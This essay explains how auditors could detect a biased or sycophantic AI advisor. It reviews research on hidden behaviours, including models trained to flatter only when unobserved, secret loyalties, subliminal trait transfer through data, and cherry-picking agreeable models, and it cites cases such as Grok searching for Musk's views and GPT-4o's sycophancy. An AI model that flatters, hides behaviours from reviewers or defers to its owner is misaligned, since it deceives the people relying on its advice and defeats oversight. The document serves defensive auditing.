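An advisor might flatter only in conditions that the auditors never reproduce. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) describes a way to look for such a habit by trying to teach it. A model that already flatters in some situations has most of what it needs to flatter in others, so a little training can spread the habit. Because a model that never flatters has more to learn, training that can change only a small share of the weights may be enough to spread an old habit but not to create a new one.

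The auditors collect a few hundred examples of blatant flattery. They train one copy of the advisor on them for about 100 steps while allowing only a random fraction, *p*, of the trainable weights to change, and train another copy with no such restriction. They then score how much each copy flatters and calculate

*R* = score after training a fraction *p* of the weights / score after training all of them

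and do the same for the base model. Suppose the advisor scores 60 out of 100 when 5% of the weights can change and 80 when all of them can, so that *R* is 0.75. If the base model scores 12 and 80, its *R* is only 0.15, which suggests that the advisor had the habit before the auditors began.

Kane and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be sycophantic only when its system prompt implied that nobody would review its answers. In that condition, it endorsed users' faulty reasoning, such as a graduate's belief that breaking a lease costs at most a month's rent because two friends had paid no more than that. Otherwise it pointed out the mistake, as a control model did in both conditions.

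The researchers tried ten ways of tricking the models into revealing the habit, and the two models showed it at indistinguishable rates. But when the researchers trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples of sycophancy, the model with the hidden habit became sycophantic faster and more strongly than the control. An advisor like this would behave well for auditors and flatter the council in private, so a method that can expose the habit without recreating the private conversation would be very useful.

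Another test drew on AuditBench, a collection of models with planted behaviours. One model gives only favourable feedback to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to everyone else, which Kane and colleagues call contextual optimism. An advisor that praised only council members would behave the same way.

Kane and colleagues trained this model on 200 examples of praise for everyday proposals that the evidence counted against. In one, a bookshop manager wants to adopt a window display that brought in 9% fewer visitors. The model picked up this habit more readily than its base model did, and the difference was clearest when 10–20% of the trainable weights could change. Auditors could run the same test on a similar advisor without knowing which group it favoured.

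The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models tested from the base model. However, the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their planted behaviour clearly and much more often than the base model did. The models that failed the screening included one that flattered users, one that deferred to users' mistakes and one with a secret loyalty to Russian interests. All three would have been good stand-ins for a biased advisor, and nobody knows whether the method would have worked on them.

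Kane and colleagues say they did not test the method in a realistic audit or establish how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. A high *R* would therefore give the council's auditors a reason to keep looking, but they could not say how likely it is that the advisor has the behaviour. The method also requires examples of the behaviour that auditors suspect, and it doesn't reveal what triggers it.

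### Where an imitation of the advisor breaks down

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no examples of the suspected behaviour. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns how the suspect handles recipes and homework, but not what it does in rare situations that the prompts don't cover. The researchers then give both models a much wider range of prompts and measure how far apart they are on each:

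gap(*x*) = sum over all layers of the distance between the suspect's activity and the imitation's activity on *x*

Layers are the successive stages of a model's processing. Prompts with large gaps show where the suspect may be doing something unusual, and prompts on related subjects tend to have large gaps too. One model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter also stood out, at six standard deviations above the average, so auditors could have noticed the subject without finding the exact trigger.

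Another of their models favoured redistribution, but only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Prompts that met both conditions had gaps about seven standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. The researchers also ranked 518 groups of prompts by their gaps and scored the ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. This model's ranking scored 0.62, the lowest of the four models they had trained themselves, while a random order would score 0.31. Auditors working down the list would probably reach the right subject, but not immediately.

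The method worked less well on political behaviour that the researchers had not planted. When they looked for censorship of topics sensitive in China in two Chinese models, the signal was much weaker. For DeepSeek's model, neither of the two relevant groups of prompts ranked in the top ten.

The method also cannot find a behaviour that appears all the time, because the imitation would learn it too. For example, an advisor that agrees with whatever its user says would also do so on ordinary prompts, so it could show no gap. An advisor that praises the article to everybody might still stand out, because ordinary prompts rarely mention unamendable laws.

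### Asking a language model to compare the answers

Auditors who can only question the two models can have a third model compare the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a claim, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

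Asking a language model to compare the answers did about as well as a more elaborate method, which passes the answers through another model and compares the internal features they activate. Both methods detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, although the difference showed up in only 3.4% of the answer pairs. Asking a language model also showed that a preview version of a commercial product, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, used more tables than the stable version. A direct count found tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable version's.

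Neither method caught a model that secretly assumed its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could have revealed that assumption, and even then it rarely appeared in the answers. Kempf and colleagues did not compare their approach with Diff Mining, and they warn against relying on their approach alone for an audit. It would still be an easy first step for the council's auditors, provided that many of the prompts concern law, history and the rights of later generations.

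### When the base model is missing or already biased

Auditors cannot always get the base model to compare the advisor with. A company may have built the advisor from a model it never released, or the council may refuse to say where the advisor came from.

Auditors can then use a related model. Haselhorst and colleagues did this for some of their suspect models, starting the imitation from a public model of the same family instead of the suspect model's direct ancestor. They still found the planted behaviours. However, two models that different teams have trained to be assistants will differ in many innocent ways, such as which requests they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering.

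Jiralerspong and Bricken went further and compared models from different families. They trained a program called a crosscoder to describe the internal activity of two models as a combination of features, which are roughly the concepts a model uses. Their version reserves some features for each model, to capture what is unique to it, and lets the two share the rest. When they compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Turning the Qwen feature up or down changed how much the model censored itself and repeated the party's narratives.

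The crosscoder found political differences without being told to look for them, which is perhaps the most encouraging result for auditors of a ruling group's advisor. In tests on artificial data, however, reserving features in this way produced more false positives than the standard design. Two unrelated models also differ in so many ways that auditors could spend weeks on differences that have nothing to do with the council.

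A biased base model causes a different problem, because subtracting its results from the advisor's removes any bias the two share. If 80% of the base model's answers favor the council's side and 82% of the advisor's do, the comparison will show a difference of only two percentage points. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the same Communist Party feature in a model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen. An auditor who compared that model only with Qwen might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The council's auditors should therefore run the identity and scrutiny tests on the base model too, and compare the advisor with at least one model from a different company in another country.

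### What a difference proves

Almost any fine-tuning leaves traces, even if it is harmless. An advisor trained on the country's statutes to draft laws would also have higher scores for "constitution" and "amendment", and perhaps for "founders".

Petrowitsch and colleagues measured this problem by training a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For most of the backdoors, no method ranked the target words highly in the control. But for one version of the model that complied with harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weight comparison showed that training had involved refusals, but not whether it had weakened them. "Musk" also ranked highly as a possible trigger in the control for the Musk model, although that control's answers about him were neutral.

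The council's auditors could build their own control if they had the training conversations. They would replace the advisor's answers with even-handed ones, fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the result, and see which differences remained. Without a control, they should treat a suspicious list of words as a reason to run a full test on that subject, and base their finding on the advisor's answers.

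Confirming a bias would not show that anyone intended it. Haselhorst and colleagues note that, for the Chinese models, the comparison could show that a difference arose in later training but not that the developers had introduced it deliberately. An engineer might have used the council's speeches only because they were the best-edited prose in the archive. The advice would be just as slanted, so auditors can report the bias without determining the motive.

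### Small models and planted behaviours

Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones a government would probably consult. Haselhorst and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and Kane and colleagues went up to 35 billion. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) made the crosscoder better at detecting narrow fine-tuning, but its ten test models had 1 to 9 billion weights. The 70-billion-weight Llama that Kocher and colleagues examined is the main exception.

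Researchers also trained in most of the behaviours deliberately, often using data on a single subject. Minder and colleagues warn that this may make such models unrealistically easy to interpret. They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting, in which a model learns whatever all its training examples have in common and carries it over into everything else.

Results on behaviours that nobody planted are mixed. The signal for Chinese censorship was weak, but Kane and colleagues got a stronger result with a Qwen model whose answers sometimes include false claims to have run computer code. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for two behaviours that the model was not known to have, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

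The council's advisor may resemble the test models more than a commercial chatbot does, because training on a few thousand conversations that all defend one ideology is the kind of narrow training that leaves readable traces. If the engineers mixed those conversations into a large and varied training set, the advisor would be more like the diluted models, on which the activity method mostly failed.

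## Reading instructions, training data and conversation logs

Auditors have to read the council's records, including the logs of its members' questions and the advisor's replies, to find a slant in the advisor's system prompt, memory or search sources, or to learn who chose its training material.

### Instructions and removal tests

An instruction to treat the founding principles as settled is easy to recognise, but others look like ordinary good sense. The prompt might include an instruction to keep constitutional advice constructive, or to be wary of foreign academics. The advisor's memory might hold a note that one member dislikes comparisons with the exiles' old constitution. The search settings might rank the party archive first and label it a neutral historical record.

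Auditors can't tell from reading such settings how much they affect a model's answers, or even in which direction. Miyazaki and Hall asked five models which party various invented Japanese voters should support. According to Stanford FSI, adding X search strengthened the left-leaning recommendations, although political discussion on X in the United States might suggest a shift to the right. The researchers also warn about models that draw on the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classify it as news media.

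Auditors can measure an element's effect by running the same questions with and without it:

effect = share of answers that endorse the council's view with the element − share without it

Reporters have done something like this with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that they asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, changes to the prompt had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Some changes were as short as an instruction to be "politically incorrect". A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

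Removing web search can be just as informative. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* covers an October 2026 study, led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, that made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. Parikh then switched off search for 30 races. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose three Democrats.

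Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was in its weights and that Grok's came from what it searched for and found. The evidence is better for GPT than for Grok, because switching off search removes information as well as slant, and a model with little information about a candidate has good reason to decline. The council's auditors could avoid this problem by replacing the council's search results with a balanced set. They should also use the council's own kind of question, because the kind of question may affect the result. A *Washington Post* test of 30-word answers on political topics, summarised in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, found Grok to be one of the most balanced chatbots.

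Removing one element at a time can miss a bias that has two sources. Suppose the council's prompt favours the article and its search index omits the critics. These invented figures show how often the advisor endorses the article:

| | Council's search index | Balanced search index |
|---|---|---|
| With the council's prompt | 82% | 80% |
| Without the council's prompt | 79% | 48% |

Removing the prompt and replacing the index together lower the figure by 34 points, but removing only the prompt lowers it by three and replacing only the index lowers it by two. An auditor who tested each change only separately would conclude that neither mattered, so auditors should test every combination. With a prompt, a memory, a search index and a filter, there are 16 combinations, which would take about 6,200 answers if each combination needs the 388 required to detect a ten-point difference.

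Auditors also need to know that they have seen all the text the advisor processes. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that one of Parikh's requests to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may have been hidden instructions. Auditors can check for such additions by comparing the amount of text the advisor processes with the amount the council has shown them.

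### When Grok looked up its owner's opinions

An advisor can defer to its owner without any instruction to do so. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches and some of its reasoning.

In *Grok*, Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the chatbot for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that it was checking whether his views would guide the answer, and replied "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

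The system prompt did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's view when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. In the Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggests that Grok treated a question about its opinion as one about the opinion of xAI's leadership.

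xAI's explanation was close to both. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. As The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports, xAI said that this was not its desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Meanwhile it added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

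The problem may have continued after that change. Shafaq News' *AI model Grok criticized for exaggerated praise of Elon Musk* (2025) reports that users posted answers in November 2025 in which Grok 4.1 ranked Musk above famous athletes, and that Musk blamed adversarial prompting. A version of the system prompt from February 2026 still included an instruction not to rely on Musk's beliefs when someone asked Grok's opinion on a contentious political topic. xAI may have kept the instruction as a precaution, or because retraining had not removed the behavior.

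Outsiders never established how often Grok consulted Elon Musk's views. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) describes tests in which Grok consulted Musk's posts about colonising Mars but did not cite him in most cases. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper on models that covertly serve one person or organisation, describes a deployed model, probably Grok, that "systematically" consulted an individual's views on some political questions.

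An auditor with xAI's logs could have counted how often Grok searched for Musk's views, on which topics, and when the searches began. The auditor could also have rerun those conversations with Musk's posts removed from the search results to see whether the answers changed. The company's internal test results might have shown whether anyone noticed the searches before the release. Asking Grok would not have helped, because its response to AFP was that consulting Musk was not a default or required step.

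### Training examples, guidelines and rewards

If removing the instructions does not remove the bias, auditors should look at the training data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* cites an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had the model's weights and training data.

A set of training conversations can be slanted even if every reply is polite and accurate. Auditors should check whether the assistant ever tells a council member that they are wrong, and whether the conversations include critics' best arguments against the ideology or only weak ones. They should also check the rater guidelines, because a seemingly harmless instruction to mark down disrespectful answers might lead raters who belong to the party to penalize any objection to the founders. Auditors can test this by giving the same guidelines and answers to outside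 raters and comparing the scores.

Many developers use those ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers automatically during later training. To find out whether it rewards agreement, auditors can write pairs of answers that match in length, tone and quality of evidence, with one supporting the council's view and the other opposing it. They then calculate

reward for agreement = average of (score of the supporting answer − score of the opposing answer)

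Suppose the reward model scores supporting answers 0.8 points higher than opposing ones, and a factual error lowers an answer's score by 0.5. Training would then favour a supporting answer with an error over an accurate opposing one. Auditors should score the same pairs with another developer's reward model, because the supporting answers may be better than the auditors realised.

#### Searching a large dataset

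Nobody can read a million training conversations. If auditors read 3,000 at random and find none slanted, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the total are slanted. That still allows for nearly 1,000 slanted conversations, which could be enough to affect the advisor's answers on one article.

An AI screener can read all of a million logged conversations. If 500 of them were slanted, and the screener caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag 450 slanted conversations and 9,995 harmless ones. People would have to read about 23 flagged conversations for each slanted one they found, which is a lot of reading but feasible.

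The auditors also need to know what the screener misses. Checking a random sample of what it passed would not help much, because only 50 slanted conversations remain among almost 990,000. They could instead write a few hundred slanted conversations, some obvious and some subtle, mix them into the data and count how many the screener catches. The result would apply only to the kinds of slant they included.

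### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People and screeners look for slant in the text, but training data can change a model's preferences without mentioning them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

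Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained under its developer's default prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt. Without the training, the figure was 8.9%.

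*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this. It reports transfer when researchers trained the whole model, and between models of different sizes and designs. Most of its detailed experiments used very small models and animal preferences, so neither paper settles how easily a political ideology would pass into an advisor built on a large model.

The finding about prompts still matters to auditors, because if they never use a system prompt when comparing the advisor with its base model, they might miss a trait that appears only under the prompt used in training. They should repeat the comparison, giving both models that prompt.

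A reward signal can also carry a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI judge passed a preference to a student model only through the scores it gave to unrelated text. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. If the council's engineers used an AI judge, auditors should ask which model it was built on.

The most worrying result for this kind of audit is that a model can be made more sycophantic just by selecting which existing data to train it on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with a public dataset of 740,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as preferred. The researchers measured how much a biasing system prompt increased a small model's preference for the marked answer in each pair, and used those scores to select 25,000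 pairs. Several different models became more sycophantic when trained on these pairs than when trained on a random selection, although nobody had written a slanted answer or altered a rating. An auditor who read the selected pairs might find nothing wrong with any of them, so auditors should ask for the full dataset and the program used to select from it.

Methods for detecting hidden traits are improving. The same researchers' method, SALVE, detected the sycophancy in the selected data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer of animal preferences without making the student model worse at its task. But in tests with 16 traits, *A balloon effect* (2026) found that forbidding the words and numbers that carried a trait did not remove it.

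Knowing which model wrote the training data helps auditors find hidden biases in it. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tried to identify the subject of a hidden bias by comparing a dataset's answers with clean answers to the same prompts. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, they scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they did not. If the council cannot say which model wrote its training conversations, auditors should put less trust in a data check that finds no bias and rely more on tests of the advisor's answers and weights.

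### How the conversations changed

Logs show what the advisor told the council, and a year of them can reveal a change that no single conversation would. Auditors can have two people read the answers in random order, with the dates hidden so that they don't expect a decline. The readers mark whether each answer raises a serious objection to the council's view. They also find each point where a member expressed displeasure, for example by saying "you sound like the exiles", without giving a new argument, and record whether the advisor then backed down.

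To see whose views moved first, auditors need a separate record of the council's views. Members could privately rate their support for the article each month, from 0 to 10, and readers could score the advisor's answers on the same scale. The results might look like this invented example:

| Months | Answers with a serious objection | Retreats after displeasure | Council's support | Advisor's support |
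|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 70 of 120 (58%) | 4 of 20 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 4–6 | 72 of 130 (55%) | 5 of 22 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 7–9 | 39 of 125 (31%) | 12 of 19 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 10–12 | 31 of 140 (22%) | 15 of 18 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

The council became more favourable to the article in months 4–6, while the advisor hardly moved. The advisor then caught up, while raising fewer objections and giving way more often. The fall in objections from 55% to 31% is too large to attribute to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 36 points if the answers are independent. An advisor that had begun to follow the council would produce this pattern.

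A drop in the advisor's objections could also have other causes. A neighbouring state's constitution may have collapsed in month 7, giving the advisor a good reason to change its mind. Or the council may have moved on to drafting details, where there was less to object to. Auditors can check the second explanation by putting the questions from month 2 to the month 12 version of the advisor. If it raises fewer objections to the same questions, the advisor has changed. Asking a fixed set of questions on a schedule would make this easier. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) did this with 12 models, using more than 12,000 questions almost daily for about four months.

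If the advisor had moved first, flattery would be a poor explanation for the change, and auditors would need to examine the arguments that persuaded the council. But even if the council moved first, the advisor's later agreement may have kept the council from changing its mind again.

An advisor can also yield because somebody changes it after the conversation. New England Public Media (2025) describes how Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of his. The logs alone would show only that the answers differed, so auditors need to compare the dates of complaints with the dates of changes to the prompt, the search sources and the weights. They can make prompt changes easier to follow by turning old versions into a browsable history, as Willison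 did with the prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude.

### Missing and edited logs

A log that the council can quietly edit is weak evidence. One remedy is to number the entries and chain their fingerprints together, using the hash function that auditors use to identify the weights:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so changing one word in a March entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the council sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control each week, it cannot rewrite older entries without creating a detectable mismatch. It could still alter entries made since it last sent a fingerprint, or write a false entry in the first place. Auditors should therefore compare the log with other records, such as server usage and minutes that mention the advisor's advice.

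Some gaps only limit what auditors can conclude. If the council has always deleted conversations after 90 days and the audit begins in month 12, nobody can reconstruct the first half of the table above. The auditors should report that they could not tell whose views changed first, and should not treat the deletion as evidence of bias.

A gap in the logs counts as a finding when the council broke its own record-keeping rules, deleted conversations after learning of the audit, or lost them in a suspicious pattern. Suppose 60 of 2,000 numbered conversations are missing, and 45 of those come from the fortnight before the vote on the article, when the council held 100 conversations. Random loss would have removed about three of those 100. The auditors wouldn't know what the missing conversations contained, but they should report the pattern and ask the council to explain it.

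xAI's published prompts contain a gap of this kind. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish its prompts so that the public could review every change, as VentureBeat reports. Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed them partly on a line in the prompt about not being afraid to offend. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line was missing from the published history. xAI updated that history by hand, so the cause may have been carelessness. But the company had promised a complete record, so an auditor should report the omission whatever the cause.

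Willison's post also shows why auditors should not be too quick to treat a gap as concealment. A more expensive version of Grok seemed to refuse to reveal its system prompt, and appeared to confirm that it had instructions to refuse. Another user then showed that the website might have failed to display the text. Willison concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

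## Detecting an advisor chosen because it agrees

The council tried ten unaltered models and kept the one that most often endorsed the article. Auditors may therefore find no slanted training data, loaded instructions or gaps in the logs. The model might give a stranger the same answers, which would mean it isn't flattering the council. But the council would have chosen another model if this one had disagreed, so its agreement is very weak evidence that the article is wise.

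People can choose an advisor because it agrees with them without meaning to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming AI, compared with the third expected from an even split. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

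Political preferences can also lead people to choose an advisor that agrees with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered people two fact-checking chatbots built on the same model, one with left-leaning news sources and instructions and the other with right-leaning ones. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

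### What the council can choose among

A council that uses only one model can still select its advice.

| The council chooses among | How it might do so | What auditors need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Models | It tries ten and keeps the most agreeable | The other nine and their answers |
| Prompts | It rewrites the system prompt until the answers seem sensible | Every draft, with the answers it produced |
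| Repeated answers | It asks the same question again and files the reply it prefers | The discarded replies |
| Questions and stopping points | It rewords the question, or ends the conversation once the advisor agrees | Every wording, and the whole of each conversation |

Auditors can easily overlook when a council chooses to end its conversations with the advisor, because a council that stops after a satisfactory answer has deleted nothing. But if it questions the advisor further after every objection and never after an endorsement, most of its conversations will end in endorsements.

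*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the choice of model and prompt can change a result. The researchers repeated 37 tasks from published social science in which a model labels texts, for example by political ideology, and the labels are used to test a hypothesis. With 18 models and a few rewordings of each prompt, they could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Where there was a real difference, they could reverse it in 68.3% of cases. They describe such manipulation as virtually undetectable afterwards, because each combination of model and prompt looks reasonable by itself. Labelling texts is a different task from giving moral advice, but a council also has to choose a model and a prompt.

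### How much selection can change the advice

Suppose auditors score models by how often they side with the council on moral questions. The scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A model picked at random has an expected score of 50. If the council tries *n* models and keeps the most agreeable,

expected score = 50 + 10 × *e*(*n*)

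where *e*(*n*) is the average height of the largest of *n* random draws, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, so the council should expect a score of about 65 from the best of 10 and 75 from the best of 100. Few councils would try 100 models, but an engineer could try 100 prompts in an afternoon.

Part of the winner's score may be luck. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. They entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, with four other models between them. They also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some developers publish only their best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which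 competes with those developers, but their test of identical models shows that selection can raise a score without any difference in quality.

If luck accounts for half the variance in the council's trial, a model that scored 65 would score about 58 on new questions. Auditors should therefore retest the advisor with another set before they report how far it leans toward the council.

When the council chooses among repeated answers, luck is all it needs. If each fresh attempt has a 20% chance of endorsing the article, the chance of at least one endorsement in ten attempts is

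1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

The uneasy members might see only the endorsement. Suppose the advisor endorses a sound proposal 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A member who starts out 50% confident in the article should become 80% confident after one favourable answer. But if the council asked ten times and showed the member one favourable answer, the member should become only about 53% confident. Ten attempts would almost certainly produce at least one endorsement of a sound article, but they would also produce one for an unsound article 89% of the time. A member who doesn't know about the other nine answers would still be 80% confident.

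Lawyers can do the same with expert witnesses. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, considers a defendant who hires one expert after another to test contaminated soil and calls only the one whose test came back clean. If each test has a 25% chance of missing the contamination, a defendant who hires ten experts has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result. In his model, when the stakes are high enough, each side keeps hiring until it gets a helpful result, and the court then learns nothing from the testimony.

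### Why tests of the chosen model miss this

A model's weights don't show why it was chosen, and better tools for examining models would not change that. If one country chose its model at random and another picked the same model out of ten because it endorsed the article, the two files would be identical, so every test would give the same results on both.

The advisor's answers are only slightly more useful. About one model in fifteen would score 65 or higher, so a council could have chosen such an agreeable model by chance.

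A series of choices is more informative than a single one. If agreement played no part, the most agreeable of ten candidates would win one time in ten, and three times in a row only once in a thousand. Auditors would still need to check whether the better models also agreed more. They could ask outsiders to rate the candidates' answers on subjects unrelated to the ideology, without telling them which model the council kept. If the council repeatedly rejected higher-rated models for more agreeable ones, quality would be a poor explanation for its choices.

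### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A developer can also select a flattering model without planning to please any particular group. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

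OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

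User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it, and we can't separate these effects using the company's account. But the release decision closely resembles a council's choice of advisor. The company had to weigh a few people's unease about the model against evidence that users liked it. An auditor who examined only the model would have missed this disagreement, so the council's auditors should ask for the notes of anyone who objected to its choice.

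OpenAI caught the sycophancy in GPT‑4o within days, partly through feedback from users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an advisor's only users are a council of seven who all enjoy its answers, none of them may ever complain.

### Opinion shopping and selective reporting

Company auditing has long had this problem. When auditors doubt that a company can stay in business, they are supposed to issue a warning called a going-concern opinion, which can frighten off lenders and investors. A company that expects one may look for a more lenient auditor, which is called opinion shopping.

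To detect whether a company chose an auditor because it agrees, researchers need to know what opinion the auditor it did not use would have given. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) explains that early studies compared opinions before and after a switch and found no improvement. But a company in decline might have received a worse opinion if it had stayed with its old auditor. The economist Clive Lennox therefore used data on companies and their auditors to predict the opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching.

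The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises a later study along these lines, which covered about 3,560 financially distressed American companies over nine years. The researchers estimated whether keeping or replacing its auditor gave each company the better chance of avoiding a warning. They counted a company as shopping if it made the choice with the better chance, and 57% did. Only 16% of the shoppers received a warning, compared with 28% of the others.

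Some companies may have made the helpful choice for innocent reasons, so the 57% figure is uncertain. The bankruptcies are stronger evidence that the opinions were too favorable. Among 142 companies that later filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the rest.

The council's auditors can put the question about the article to the rejected models, with the same background material, instead of having to predict their answers as accounting researchers would. This works only while the models are available, and developers withdraw old ones, so the council should keep a copy of each candidate, or full transcripts if it can't keep a copy.

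Selective reporting in science is similar, except that researchers choose which results to publish. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues measured it in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). Companies seeking approval for a new drug must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the team used the FDA's files as the full list and checked how medical journals had reported each trial.

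For four newer antidepressants, journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). The other eight were either missing or written up in a way that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. For older antidepressants, journals accurately reported only 11% of negative trials. Between the two sets of trials, journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required them to report results. These rules may explain much of the improvement, though the researchers compared different drugs at different times and had only 30 newer trials.

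Turner and colleagues could find the unpublished trials only because the FDA had the full list. A ruling council has no equivalent of the FDA, so someone outside its control would have to receive the list of candidate advisors before the council knows which one it prefers.

### The records auditors need

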